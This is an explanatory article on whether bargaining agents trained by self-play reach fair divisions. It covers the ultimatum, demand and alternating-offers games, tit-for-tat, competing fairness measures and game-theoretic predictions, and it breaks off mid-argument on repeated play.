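# Fairness between self-taught bargaining agents: does it arise, and how is it measured?

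## Bargaining games, self-play and tit-for-tat

In bargaining, two or more parties decide how to divide something they can have only if they agree. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 60 euros for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to 100. They have 40 euros to share. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than no sale, and each price divides the 40 euros differently. Economists call the amount at stake the surplus, and they use "no-deal outcome" for what each side has if the talks fail.

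Computer scientists have built programs that learn to bargain by trial and error, rewarded only for their own share. A common way to train them is self-play, in which a program bargains against itself, an earlier version of itself, or another program that is learning at the same time. Some pairs settle on even divisions without being instructed to be fair, while others end in lopsided deals or no deal. The game and the opponent heavily affect what we can infer about the programs from an even division.

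### The bargaining games

In the ultimatum game, each player moves once. A proposer suggests how to divide, say, 10 coins, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, the coins are divided as proposed; if not, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about coins should accept even 1 coin, since refusing yields 0, and a proposer who expects this should offer 1 and keep 9. Güth and Kocher (2013) explain in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that other pairs of strategies are stable too. For example, if the responder will refuse anything below 5 and the proposer offers 5, neither gains by changing strategy alone. But the responder's threat to refuse low offers is not credible, because a responder who was actually offered 1 coin would lose that coin by refusing.

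In a game of alternating offers, a responder who refuses an offer may make a counter-offer, and the two keep taking turns. The surplus usually shrinks each round, which gives both sides a reason to settle early. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies each side's share by δ^(t−1), where t is the round and δ is the game discount. With 100 coins and δ = 0.9, the surplus is 100 in the first round, 90 in the second and 81 in the third, so an even split in round three gives each side 40.5 instead of 50. Many versions add a deadline after which both sides get nothing. The number of rounds affects who has the advantage. A one-round game is the ultimatum game, in which the proposer has all the power. In a two-round game, the other player makes the last offer and has the advantage, unless the delay shrinks the surplus so much that the last offer is worth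 little.

In the demand game, both players write down a demand at the same moment, and each gets what they asked for if the demands add up to no more than the surplus. With 10 coins to split, demands of 5 and 5 are both met, and so are demands of 7 and 3. Demands of 6 and 6 leave both players with nothing, and demands of 4 and 4 leave 2 coins unclaimed. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is stable, so the rules alone do not favour the even split.

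Two sides dividing several goods that they value differently can both gain from a better division, which is impossible when they split a single pile of coins. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known format of this kind. Two players see the same collection of five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has a private list of what the items are worth. Each list adds up to 10 points over the whole collection, and some items have value for both players, so they cannot both score 10. They negotiate in ordinary English. Both score 0 if they give up, which they may do after ten turns, or if they report different deals at the end. Among 5,808 dialogues between people, about 80% ended in agreement, and the average score was 6.0. About 77% of the agreed deals lay on the Pareto frontier, the set of divisions in which neither side can gain without the other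 losing.

In a sample dialogue from *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), two agents divide four books, a hat and a ball. To the trained agent, each book is worth 0, the hat 7 and the ball 3; to its partner, each book is worth 1, the hat 6 and the ball 0. The agent took the hat and the ball, for 10 points, and the partner took the four books, for 4. No even deal was available. The books are useless to the agent and the ball is useless to the partner, so they compete only for the hat, and giving it to the partner would change the score from 10–4 to 3–10. The smallest possible gap is 3 points, for instance 7–4, which would require the agent to give the ball to a partner who has no use for it. The case for calling the agent greedy is much stronger in another of the dialogues, where both sides had identical values and the agent took 8 points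 to the partner's 2, although a 6–4 division was possible.

### How people play

People do not play the ultimatum game as narrow self-interest predicts. In the first experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published in 1982, 7 of 21 proposers offered exactly half, and the mean offer was 37%, according to the figures Falk gives in *Experimental and behavioral economics*. A week later, with experienced players, the mean fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

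Later studies found somewhat higher typical offers. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40%, with 16% of offers refused. The newest summary, *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026), reports a mean offer of 41.5%. Half is the most common offer, and fewer than 4% of proposers offer a tenth or less. The mean acceptance threshold, the smallest share a responder will take, is 27.1%, so the average proposer offers considerably more than the average responder requires.

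As a rule of thumb, most offers lie between 40% and 50%, and responders often refuse offers below 20%. Sources differ on how often. Güth and Kocher describe acceptance as falling quickly towards zero below that level, while Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2025), in *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, put the chance of refusal at about one half. Even at the lower refusal rate, very low offers earn the proposer less than moderate ones. A proposer who offers 1 coin out of 10 and is refused half the time earns 4.5 coins on average. An offer of 5 earns 5, and an offer of 4, which responders almost always accept, earns nearly 6. So a proposer with no interest in fairness, but some experience of human responders, would offer about 40%.

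These figures come mostly from industrial societies and do not hold everywhere, so a program that matches "the human benchmark" matches the habits of only some people. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) collects earlier results from small-scale societies. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, the mean offer was 25%, and responders rejected fewer than 5% of offers. Among the Aché, the most common offer was 50%, and nobody rejected an offer. Hadza responders rejected 24% of all offers and 43% of offers of 20% or less.

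### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. The program follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible move. It makes a move and receives a numerical reward. An update then makes moves with higher rewards than usual more likely and those with lower rewards less likely.

One update by hand makes this concrete. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game chooses between offering 1 coin and offering 4. It keeps a score for each offer, both scores start at zero, and equal scores mean equal probabilities. Its average reward so far is 5. It offers 1, the responder accepts, and it keeps 9. The update for the offer it made is

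change in score = step size × (reward − average reward) × (1 − probability of that offer).

With a step size of 0.1 this comes to 0.1 × (9 − 5) × 0.5 = +0.2, and the score of the other offer falls by the same amount. The program turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the chance of offering 1 coin next time is e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e^−0.2), or about 60%. Had the responder refused, the reward would have been 0 and the chance would have fallen to about 38%. The responder's payoff doesn't enter the calculation, so it can affect what the proposer learns only through the responder's decision to accept or refuse.

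Lewis and colleagues trained their negotiators with REINFORCE, a rule of this family, which they applied to every word the program produced. The reward was the final score minus a running average. They gave less credit to words further from the end of the dialogue, by a factor of 0.95 per word, so a word ten places from the end got about 60% of the credit of the last one. Papers call this number a discount factor, the same name they use for the rate at which a surplus shrinks, but the learning discount is part of the training method and doesn't change the amount being divided.

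What the proposer learns depends on its opponent. A scripted opponent follows a fixed rule, so each offer has a fixed average payoff, and the proposer's task is to find the offer with the highest one. Against a script that accepts everything, offering 1 coin earns 9 and offering 4 earns 6, so the updates push the policy towards offering 1. Against a script that imitates human responders, offering 1 earns 4.5 on average and offering 4 earns nearly 6, so the same updates push the policy towards the more generous offer of 4.

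In self-play, the proposer's payoffs change as the responder learns. The responder gets 1 coin for accepting an offer of 1 and nothing for refusing it, so it learns from such offers to accept them. The proposer's average payoff from offering 1 then rises from 4.5 towards 9, and at some point exceeds its payoff from offering 4. But the proposer may have stopped making small offers before that point. The responder then gets no more practice in accepting them, and the pair can stay at offers of 4 coins indefinitely. Where they settle can depend on which side learns faster, how each behaved at the start, and luck.

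Researchers use the term "self-play" inconsistently, which matters when comparing results. Lewis and colleagues called their method self-play, but only one side learned. They froze its partner, a model trained to imitate people, because the dialogue drifted away from human language when both sides learned. The learner therefore faced a fixed partner and learned to exploit it. The imitating model scored 5.4 to 5.5 against a copy of itself, and after reinforcement learning the program beat it by 7.1 to 4.2. But against people, the retrained program scored 4.3 to their 5.0, and only 67% of its dialogues ended in agreement, compared with 77% for the imitating model.

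### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat, the scripted opponent researchers use most often, comes from a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet two defectors end up with less than two cooperators. When the same players meet many times, each can base its next move on the other's earlier moves, and cooperating can earn more points over time.

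Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated game and played them against one another. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second drew 63. In the second, Axelrod kept the length of the matches secret so that no program could plan a defection for the last round. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both tournaments. It cooperates on the first move and from then on copies the other side's previous move.

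Axelrod traced tit-for-tat's success to a few properties. It is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, and it forgives as soon as the other side cooperates again. An opponent that defects once and then returns to cooperation scores 5 to tit-for-tat's 0 in one round and 0 to its 5 in the next, so the two end up level. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, and over five rounds against a program that always defects, it loses 9 to 4. It won the tournaments on total score, by establishing high-scoring cooperation with many different opponents.

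Later work has somewhat weakened tit-for-tat's reputation. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original programs running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which behaves much like tit-for-tat but can break out of cycles of retaliation, won most of the rest. The field was also friendly. Programs cooperated on 75% of moves on average, and many entrants knew the first tournament's result and had designed for it.

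Errors are a known weakness of tit-for-tat. If one of two players using it defects by accident, they alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, each averaging 2.5 a round instead of 3, until another accident breaks the pattern. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, Borufsen's entry came tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. In a larger field of 272 programs, strategies produced by automated training took most of the top places, and the best of Axelrod's original entries came sixteenth.

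For bargaining, researchers adapt tit-for-tat to copy concessions instead of moves, so an agent using it concedes in proportion to the other side's concessions. A learner facing this agent can get a better offer only by making a better offer itself.

### Even results, fair processes and fair dispositions

"Fair" can describe a division, the process that produced it, or the parties themselves. Studies of learning agents mostly measure the division, which alone doesn't show whether the process or the parties were fair.

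If two identical copies of a program play the demand game and always name the same number, they get equal payoffs whatever that number is, whether 5 each, 4 each or, if both demand 6, nothing. The symmetry of the set-up guarantees this, however greedy the program is. Equal average payoffs can also hide unequal divisions. If a coin toss decides who proposes in each ultimatum game and every game ends 9–1, both players average 5 coins.

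The process can also make an uneven division acceptable. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which people bid at auction for the roles of proposer and responder. Equal splits almost disappeared, and responders got about a third of the surplus, which matched the prices of the roles, since proposers had paid about twice as much as responders. For programs, the corresponding questions are whether both sides have the same moves, information and chance of making the last offer.

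A disposition to be fair is a behavioural trait, a stable tendency that shows across opponents, so it cannot be identified from a single pairing. The proposer that learned to offer 4 coins to human-like responders did so because they refuse low offers. Testing whether it has any other reason to offer that much requires removing the responders' ability to refuse. Experimenters do this with people in the dictator game, where the average gift drops to a little over a quarter of the money. People's generosity in the ultimatum game is therefore only partly due to caution about being refused.

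Weak opponents make a good test for the same reason. Tit-for-tat keeps cooperating with a program that always cooperates, although it could score 5 points a round instead of 3 by defecting. Knight and colleagues found that the winners in the field of 272, by contrast, cooperated strongly with one another but much less with low-ranking programs, some of which they appeared to exploit. Matches among the winners alone would not have revealed this difference.

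## Ways to measure whether a division is fair

Measures of fairness score the result of a negotiation numerically, and they often conflict. A small game from Chang's work on neural bargainers shows where they differ. Two sides divide three items, which can be split. The first side values the items at 1, 2 and 3 points, and the second values them at 3, 2 and 1, so all three are worth 6 points in total to each side. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

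The simplest division cuts every item in half, which gives each side a score of 3, written (3, 3). Both can do better by taking more of what they value most. If the first side takes item three, the second side takes item one, and they halve item two, the scores are (4, 4). If the first side instead takes all of items two and three, the scores are (5, 3).

The Pareto frontier of this game runs in straight lines through (0, 6), (3, 5), (5, 3) and (6, 0). Between (3, 5) and (5, 3), the sides divide item two, which both value at 2 points, so one side's gain equals the other's loss and the payoffs add up to 8. Beyond (5, 3), the first side can gain only by taking pieces of item one, and the second side loses 3 points for each point the first side gains.

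### Gaps, sums and products

The payoff gap is |u₁ − u₂|, where u₁ and u₂ are the two sides' payoffs. It is 0 at both (3, 3) and (4, 4), so it doesn't reflect the 2 points that halving everything wastes. It is also 0 at (2, 2), which results if each side takes the item it values least and they halve item two. If the items can't be cut, the gap is exactly 2 for every division, from (1, 3) to (5, 3), except those that give everything to one side.

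Some researchers use a ratio instead. Two 2026 papers by Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues both call theirs "reward fairness" but use different formulas. *The Coordination Gap* divides the smallest payoff by the largest, which gives 0.6 for (5, 3). *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* divides the total payoff by the number of players times the largest payoff, which gives 8/10 = 0.8. The first formula leaves out players with a payoff of zero, so it gives (6, 0) a perfect score of 1, while the second gives it 0.5. If nobody gets anything, both formulas come to 0/0, and a researcher who treats equal payoffs as perfectly fair would give this total failure a perfect score.

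The smaller payoff, min(u₁, u₂), measures how well the worse-off side does. It is 3 at both (3, 3) and (5, 3), so it does not reflect the two points wasted at (3, 3). The sum, u₁ + u₂, does reflect this waste, since it is 6 at (3, 3) and 8 at (5, 3). However, it is also 8 at (4, 4), so it does not measure how evenly the points are divided.

The Nash product multiplies the two sides' gains over no deal:

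(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the no-deal payoffs, both 0 here. The product is 9 at (3, 3), 15 at (5, 3) and 16 at (4, 4), the highest value in the game, which makes (4, 4) the Nash point. The product rewards both a larger total and a more even one, because two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. But a single value doesn't reveal which of the two is lacking. A product of 15 could come from (5, 3) or from a wasteful but even result of about (3.87, 3.87).

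One advantage of the Nash product over the payoff gap, the smaller payoff and the sum is that its ranking of divisions doesn't depend on the units of each side's payoff. Suppose the second side's values were 6, 4 and 2 instead of 3, 2 and 1. The division that gave (4, 4) would then give (4, 8). Every Nash product would double, so the same division would still have the highest one. But the payoff gap would rise from 0 to 4, and equal payoffs on the frontier would require giving the first side items two and three and a seventh of item one. Making both lists of values add up to the same total, as in this game and the game with books, hats and balls, sets the units by convention.

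### Distance to the Nash point and to the frontier

Another approach is to measure how far a result lies from an ideal. The distance to the Nash point here is

√((u₁ − 4)² + (u₂ − 4)²).

The distance from (4, 4) is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41, for both (3, 3) and (5, 3). At (3, 3) both sides are a point short, while at (5, 3) one side has a point too many and the other a point too few, so the distance doesn't show whether an outcome is wasteful or lopsided.

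The distance from a division to the Pareto frontier measures only waste. It is 1.41 at (3, 3), whose nearest frontier point is (4, 4), and 0 at both (5, 3) and (6, 0), even though one side takes everything at (6, 0).

| Measure | (3, 3) | (5, 3) | (4, 4) | (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff gap | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Smaller payoff | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Nash product | 9 | 15 | 16 | 0 |
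| Distance to the Nash point | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Distance to the frontier | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Chang's results, distance to the Nash point did not separate wasteful deals from lopsided ones. In two tests against scripted opponents, the average distance to that point was nearly the same, at 1.64 and 1.59. But the average distance to the frontier was 0.54 in the first test and 0.08 in the second, so the first wasted far more. Chang describes the second set of results as the fairest among several variants of the program because it came closest to the Nash point. Those deals were efficient, but they favoured the program. They clustered around (5, 3), and the program averaged 4.99 of its 6 possible points.

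Other tests require only that each side get enough. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including envy-freeness, which requires that no side prefer the other's share to its own. The divisions (3, 3), (5, 3) and (4, 4) are all envy-free. At (5, 3), the second side values its own share, item one, at 3 points and the first side's two items also at 3, so it would not prefer to swap.

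### When the two sides' positions differ

The three-item game is symmetric, meaning that for every possible result, the same result with the sides swapped is also possible. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that in such games, all criteria that ignore which side is which support the same even outcome, provided the sides can toss a coin where necessary. The choice of criterion matters more in asymmetric games.

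Suppose two sides divide 100 units, but the first can use at most 50. Both get nothing without a deal. An equal split gives 50/50. So does the Nash point, since 50 × 50 is the largest product available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂),

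where m₁ and m₂ are the most each side could get without leaving the other worse off than no deal. Here the first side's best case is 50 and the second's is 100, so the second should get twice as much. The result is about 33/67, and each side gets two thirds of its best case.

The argument for 50/50 relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If both sides could use all 100 units, the Nash point would be 50/50. The limit on the first side removes only divisions that neither maximize the Nash product nor split the units equally, so there seems to be no reason to change the answer. The argument for 33/67 is that a 50/50 division gives the first side everything it can use, but gives the second side only half of what it can use. An objection to 33/67 is that the first side could use the 17 units it gives up, and loses them only because it can't use more than 50.

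Stastny and colleagues say that Kalai–Smorodinsky has resource monotonicity, the property that better options never make a side worse off, but it has only a weaker form of this property. In this example, if the first side becomes able to use all 100 units, the division moves from 33/67 to 50/50. The second side loses 17 units even though every earlier division is still possible.

A different kind of inequality arises when one side can do better without a deal. Suppose that, in the three-item game, the first side could get 2 points elsewhere and the second side 3. The Nash point moves to (3.5, 4.5), where each side gains 1.5 points over no deal. Equal relative gains, a criterion from Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, requires that both payoffs be the same multiple of what the sides would get without agreement:

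u₁ / d₁ = u₂ / d₂.

On the frontier this gives (3.2, 4.8), where each side gets 1.6 times its no-deal payoff.

| Criterion | 100 units, first side can use 50 | Three items, no deal worth 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 / 50 | 4.00 / 4.00 |
| Nash point | 50 / 50 | 3.50 / 4.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 33 / 67 | 3.69 / 4.31 |
| Equal relative gains | undefined | 3.20 / 4.80 |

Equal relative gains is undefined when the parties get nothing without a deal, as in the ultimatum game. It also carries over any inequality in the no-deal payoffs, which researchers have some freedom to choose. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two firms that would earn more by restricting output than by competing. In the most unequal case, one firm's unit cost is 1 and the other's is 37. If "no deal" means ordinary competition, the firms earn 1,764 and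 36, so the criterion assigns the efficient firm 49 times as much as the other. If it means that each firm's rival floods the market, the ratio falls to about 25. A study that reports equal relative gains should therefore state which no-deal outcome it assumes.

Maximising the sum has a worse problem in this market, because the largest joint profit comes from closing the less efficient firm, which would then earn nothing instead of the 36 it earns by competing. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the sum doesn't usually count as a bargaining solution, because it can leave one side worse off than with no deal.

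Impartial people can disagree about which criterion to use. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, two players must coordinate on one of two options, with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), and get nothing if they fail. The first option has the larger total, and the second has the larger minimum payoff. A coin toss between them has the highest Nash product, with average payoffs of (3, 1.5). But some results cannot be defended on impartial grounds. If the options were (15, 10) and (1, 11), for example, an impartial person would have to reject (1, 11), because they would consider it as good as (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10).

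Stastny and colleagues allow for this disagreement by using several criteria. For each one, they divide a result's improvement over no deal by the largest possible improvement, and they take the highest fraction as the result's score. If the criteria are the sum of the payoffs and the smaller payoff, (5, 3) scores 1 in the original three-item game and (3, 3) scores 0.75. The measure detects waste, but it does not lower the score of an unequal result that is best by one of the criteria.

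### Averages over many rounds

Two agents that bargain repeatedly can divide points fairly over time without doing so in any single round. If they alternate between (5, 3) and (3, 5), their average payoffs are (4, 4), which is the Nash point, but each round's payoffs are 1.41 away from it. A study will therefore report a distance of 0 if it averages the payoffs first, or 1.41 if it averages the distances.

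Averaging can also hide waste. If the sides take turns getting everything, each round ends at (6, 0) or (0, 6), and both results lie on the frontier. The average distance to the frontier, which Chang uses, would therefore be 0, even though the sides average (3, 3) and would both gain from settling on (4, 4) every time.

Averages also don't show how long each side waits for its turn. One side might get the higher payoff of 5 in the first fifty rounds and the other in the next fifty. If payoffs lose a tenth of their value each round, the second side's extra points are worth about 0.5% as much as the first side's, compared with 90% if the sides alternate every round.

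To measure turn-taking, Papadopoulos and colleagues slide a window over the rounds that is as many rounds wide as there are players. One of their measures counts the players who won alone exactly once in the window and divides by the number of wins, including shared ones. For two sides competing for the 5, strict alternation scores 1 in every window. Taking two turns each (A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A) scores about 0.5 on average. If one side wins the first fifty rounds and the other wins the next fifty, only one of the 99 windows scores 1, and the average is 0.01.

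One test of such measures used a game in which several learners compete for one prize. A player who reaches it alone gets 100 points. If some but not all of the players arrive together, each of them gets a smaller share, and if everyone arrives at once, nobody gets anything. With three learners, the main turn-taking measure, which also penalises shared wins, was 0.134, compared with 0.359 for players who moved at random. In the same game, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that reward fairness was above 0.92 in groups of three or more. Random players can also score above 0.9 on reward fairness, so a high value isn't evidence that the learners have coordinated. Comparing learners with random players is an easy check that applies equally to bargaining.

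Equal turns are not always fair. In the market that Martin and colleagues study, the two firms could take turns as the only seller. In the most unequal case, the efficient firm would then earn an average of about 1,013 and the other about 365. The efficient firm earns 1,764 by competing, so it would lose about 750 by taking equal turns.

### Even averages that the set-up guarantees

Identical copies of a program earn equal payoffs in the demand game however greedy they are, and alternating roles has the same effect on averages in games that favour one seat. If a policy earns V₁ against itself when it moves first and V₂ when it moves second, each copy averages

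(V₁ + V₂) / 2.

The gap is zero for every policy. In the three-item game, a policy that always takes 5 points as first mover and accepts 3 as second mover averages 4 across the two seats, the same as a policy that proposes (4, 4). The gap therefore stays at zero throughout training, so a graph of it can't show whether fairness is emerging.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), language models repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round one player values a coin at 10 points and the other at 1, and each player has the higher value equally often over time. If both demand all the coins, each gets 5, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, and both average 27.5 over time. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, the payoffs are 100 and 0, and both average 50. The trained models came very close to these averages,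 with 27.5 each for greedy pairs and 49.9 each for cooperative ones.

In both greedy and cooperative pairs, the two sides earn the same on average, so the average payoff gap can't distinguish the pairs. The gap within a single round is misleading because it is smaller for the greedy pair (45 points) than for the cooperative pair (100 points). The greedy pair also divides the coins equally every time. The average payoff does differ between the pairs, because greed is wasteful in this game. If there were only one pile of coins that both sides valued equally, greedy and generous pairs would have the same average payoff as long as they reached agreement.

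Two players with separate policies can earn unequal totals even if they alternate roles. In an ultimatum game over 100 coins, suppose one player always offers 30 and the other always offers 50, and both accept. Over two rounds, the first player gets 70 + 50 = 120 coins and the second gets 30 + 50 = 80.

Fixing the seats and reporting each seat's payoff removes the effect of alternation. Researchers can then swap the seats to see what causes any difference. La Malfa and colleagues use a related test for groups of agents, some of which have a handicap such as slow movement. They reverse who has the handicap and add up the changes in the agents' expected payoffs:

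Σ |Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π′)|,

where Jᵢ is agent i's expected payoff, and π and π′ are the agents' policies before and after the reversal. In bargaining, the equivalent is to exchange the value lists or the right to move first. If the 5 points go to whoever moves first, the game favours that seat. If they go to the same program in both seats, that program is the tougher bargainer. This comparison requires two different programs, since with two copies of one program any difference must come from the seats.

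### Fair offers and acceptance thresholds

Counting the moves themselves avoids this problem. In Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, each player in an ultimatum game chooses one of three offers and one of three acceptance thresholds: a low share such as 30%, exactly half, or a high share such as 80%. The frequency of fair offers is the number of players offering half divided by the number of players,

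f = (1/N) × Σ I(offerᵢ = 50%),

where I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The same formula with thresholds in place of offers gives the frequency of fair thresholds. Zheng and colleagues average both over 1,000 rounds and 100 separate runs.

On this measure, a pair that always offers 30% scores 0 and a pair that always offers half scores 1, although their average payoffs are the same. It is more informative to look at the offer together with the smallest share the responder will accept than at either alone. A proposer that offers half may be avoiding refusal if the responder demands half, but if the responder would take 30%, a proposer that keeps offering half is giving away 20% of the surplus for no immediate return.

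The measure depends on which offers researchers count as fair. If the low option is 45%, choosing it counts as unfair, although the average person offers less. Averaging over runs also hides differences between pairs. A frequency of 80% could mean that every pair offers half in four rounds out of five, or that four pairs in five always do so and the fifth never does. Researchers can distinguish these cases by looking at the distribution across runs. In most negotiations, players don't state the lowest offer they would accept, so researchers have to estimate it from a range of accepted and refused offers. That range must include low offers, which trained proposers may have stopped making.

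### Inferring a disposition from choices

A fair offer can still come from pure self-interest. To describe the disposition behind a choice, economists often use a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It assumes that people care about their own payoff but dislike inequality, which economists call inequity aversion. For two sides, the first side's satisfaction is

U₁ = u₁ − α × max(u₂ − u₁, 0) − β × max(u₁ − u₂, 0).

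The number α measures how much the first side dislikes getting less than the other side, and β measures how much it dislikes getting more. A purely self-interested side has α = β = 0.

The first side's choices in the three-item game put bounds on α and β. Suppose it can pick between (5, 3) and (4, 4), and the other side has no say. The first option is worth 5 − 2β and the second 4, so choosing (4, 4) implies a β of at least 0.5. Giving up (5, 1) for (4, 4) requires a β of only 0.25. Choices that could leave the first side behind provide information about α. With any positive α, the first side prefers the wasteful (3, 3) to (3, 5), since this removes the other side's lead without lowering its own score. Choosing (2, 2) over (3, 5) wastes even more and gives up a point, which implies a stronger aversion to inequality, with an α of at least 0.5.

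In the ultimatum game, the acceptance threshold gives an estimate of α. A responder who is just willing to accept a share s, below half, is indifferent between that offer and nothing, so s − α(1 − 2s) = 0 and

α = s / (1 − 2s).

The average human threshold of 27.1% corresponds to an α of about 0.59. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. It also estimates both for language models, using games with 2 to 10 coins, repeated 100 times per setting. These estimates have limited precision because offers must be in whole coins. A responder who accepts 3 coins out of 10 but refuses 2 could have an α anywhere between 0.33 and 0.75, and with only 2 coins, the only offer below half is zero.

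The same study uses the average offer to estimate β, which is harder to justify because proposers may also raise their offers to avoid refusal. The dictator game removes that motive, but the formula predicts that a player in that game keeps everything if β is below 0.5 and gives half if it is above 0.5. A single game therefore shows only which side of 0.5 the player's β is on. A usable estimate needs many choices in which the player is ahead and the amount they must give up to reduce the gap varies.

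For a program trained only on its own payoff, a positive α describes its behaviour and does not necessarily indicate a dislike of inequality. Refusing low offers in repeated play can lead to better offers later, so a purely self-interested learner may acquire a high threshold. Researchers can look for this by comparing its refusals in repeated games with those in single games against unfamiliar opponents. If it refuses low offers in both, the refusals are at least a behavioural trait, whatever their cause.

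A good fit alone is weak evidence. Pure self-interest is one case of the formula, so fitting α and β freely will always describe the choices at least as well as self-interest does. A more demanding test is to estimate α and β from one set of choices and use them to predict what the program does in a different game.

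## What game theory and evolutionary models predict

An even division between self-taught agents is evidence of fairness only if selfish agents would have divided the surplus differently. Game theory has two standards for predicting what selfish agents would do. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, but the equilibrium may depend on a threat that a selfish agent would not carry out, such as refusing any offer below 5 coins out of 10. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats because each side's plan must be its best choice at every point the game could reach, even those it never reaches.

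### What selfish bargainers would agree on

Backward induction finds subgame-perfect equilibria by starting from the last decision, which in the ultimatum game is the responder's. A selfish responder accepts any positive share, so the proposer keeps all but the smallest unit it can offer, or the whole surplus if there is no smallest unit.

A second round shifts the advantage to the responder, who can now refuse the first offer and make a counter-offer. With 100 coins and a game discount δ of 0.9, 90 coins remain in the second round. The counter-offer is the last move, so it would win the responder all 90. The responder therefore refuses anything below 90 in the first round, and the first proposer keeps 10. With a third round, the first proposer makes the last offer again. The responder could then keep only 9 of the 90 coins in round two, so it accepts 9 in round one, and the first proposer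 keeps 91.

In general, if s(T) is the first proposer's share with T rounds to go, then s(1) = 1 and s(T) = 1 − δ × s(T−1). The solution is

s(T) = (1 − (−δ)^T) / (1 + δ).

*Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)* notes that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the T-round game. With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 24.7% in a six-round game and 77.8% in a seven-round game.

Without a deadline there is no last move to start from, but every round looks the same to whoever is proposing. If a proposer always gets a share x, a responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx now. The proposer must offer that much, so x = 1 − δx and

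x = 1 / (1 + δ),

or 52.6% for δ = 0.9. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, introduced this game. A short argument shows that no other division is subgame-perfect. Let M and m be the highest and lowest shares a proposer could get in any such equilibrium. A responder can always get at least δm by refusing, so M is at most 1 − δm. It never needs more than δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. Subtracting gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal.

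The table gives the first proposer's share for three values of δ.

| Rounds | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 65.6% | 24.7% | 2.9% |
| 7 | 67.2% | 77.8% | 97.1% |
| No deadline | 66.7% | 52.6% | 50.3% |

When agents discount delayed payoffs only slightly, the split is nearly even without a deadline and extremely lopsided with a close one. In the two-round game with δ = 0.5, two entirely selfish agents that learned to play perfectly would split the surplus exactly in half.

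Small changes to the rules also change the predicted split. If the two sides lose value at different rates, the first proposer's share without a deadline is (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂). It gets 71% if its own discount factor is 0.9 and the other side's is 0.8, but only 36% if these are swapped. Rubinstein also considered bargainers who pay a fixed cost per round instead of watching the surplus shrink. If the first proposer's cost is even slightly lower, it gets everything. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) lets both players visibly commit to a share before each round. As the deadline moves further away and the cost of committing approaches zero, the first mover's advantage passes to the second mover, who gets 52.6% at δ = 0.9.

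### Why repeated play allows almost any division

Agents in training usually meet many times, with a new surplus to divide each time. This repetition can make threats to refuse an offer credible when they would not be in a single game.

Suppose the same proposer and responder play the ultimatum game over 10 coins indefinitely, and let γ be the weight they give to a payoff one round later or, equivalently, the chance that another round follows. The proposer plans to offer 5 coins, and the responder plans to refuse anything less. If the responder ever accepts less, both switch permanently to the selfish equilibrium, in which the proposer offers 1 coin.

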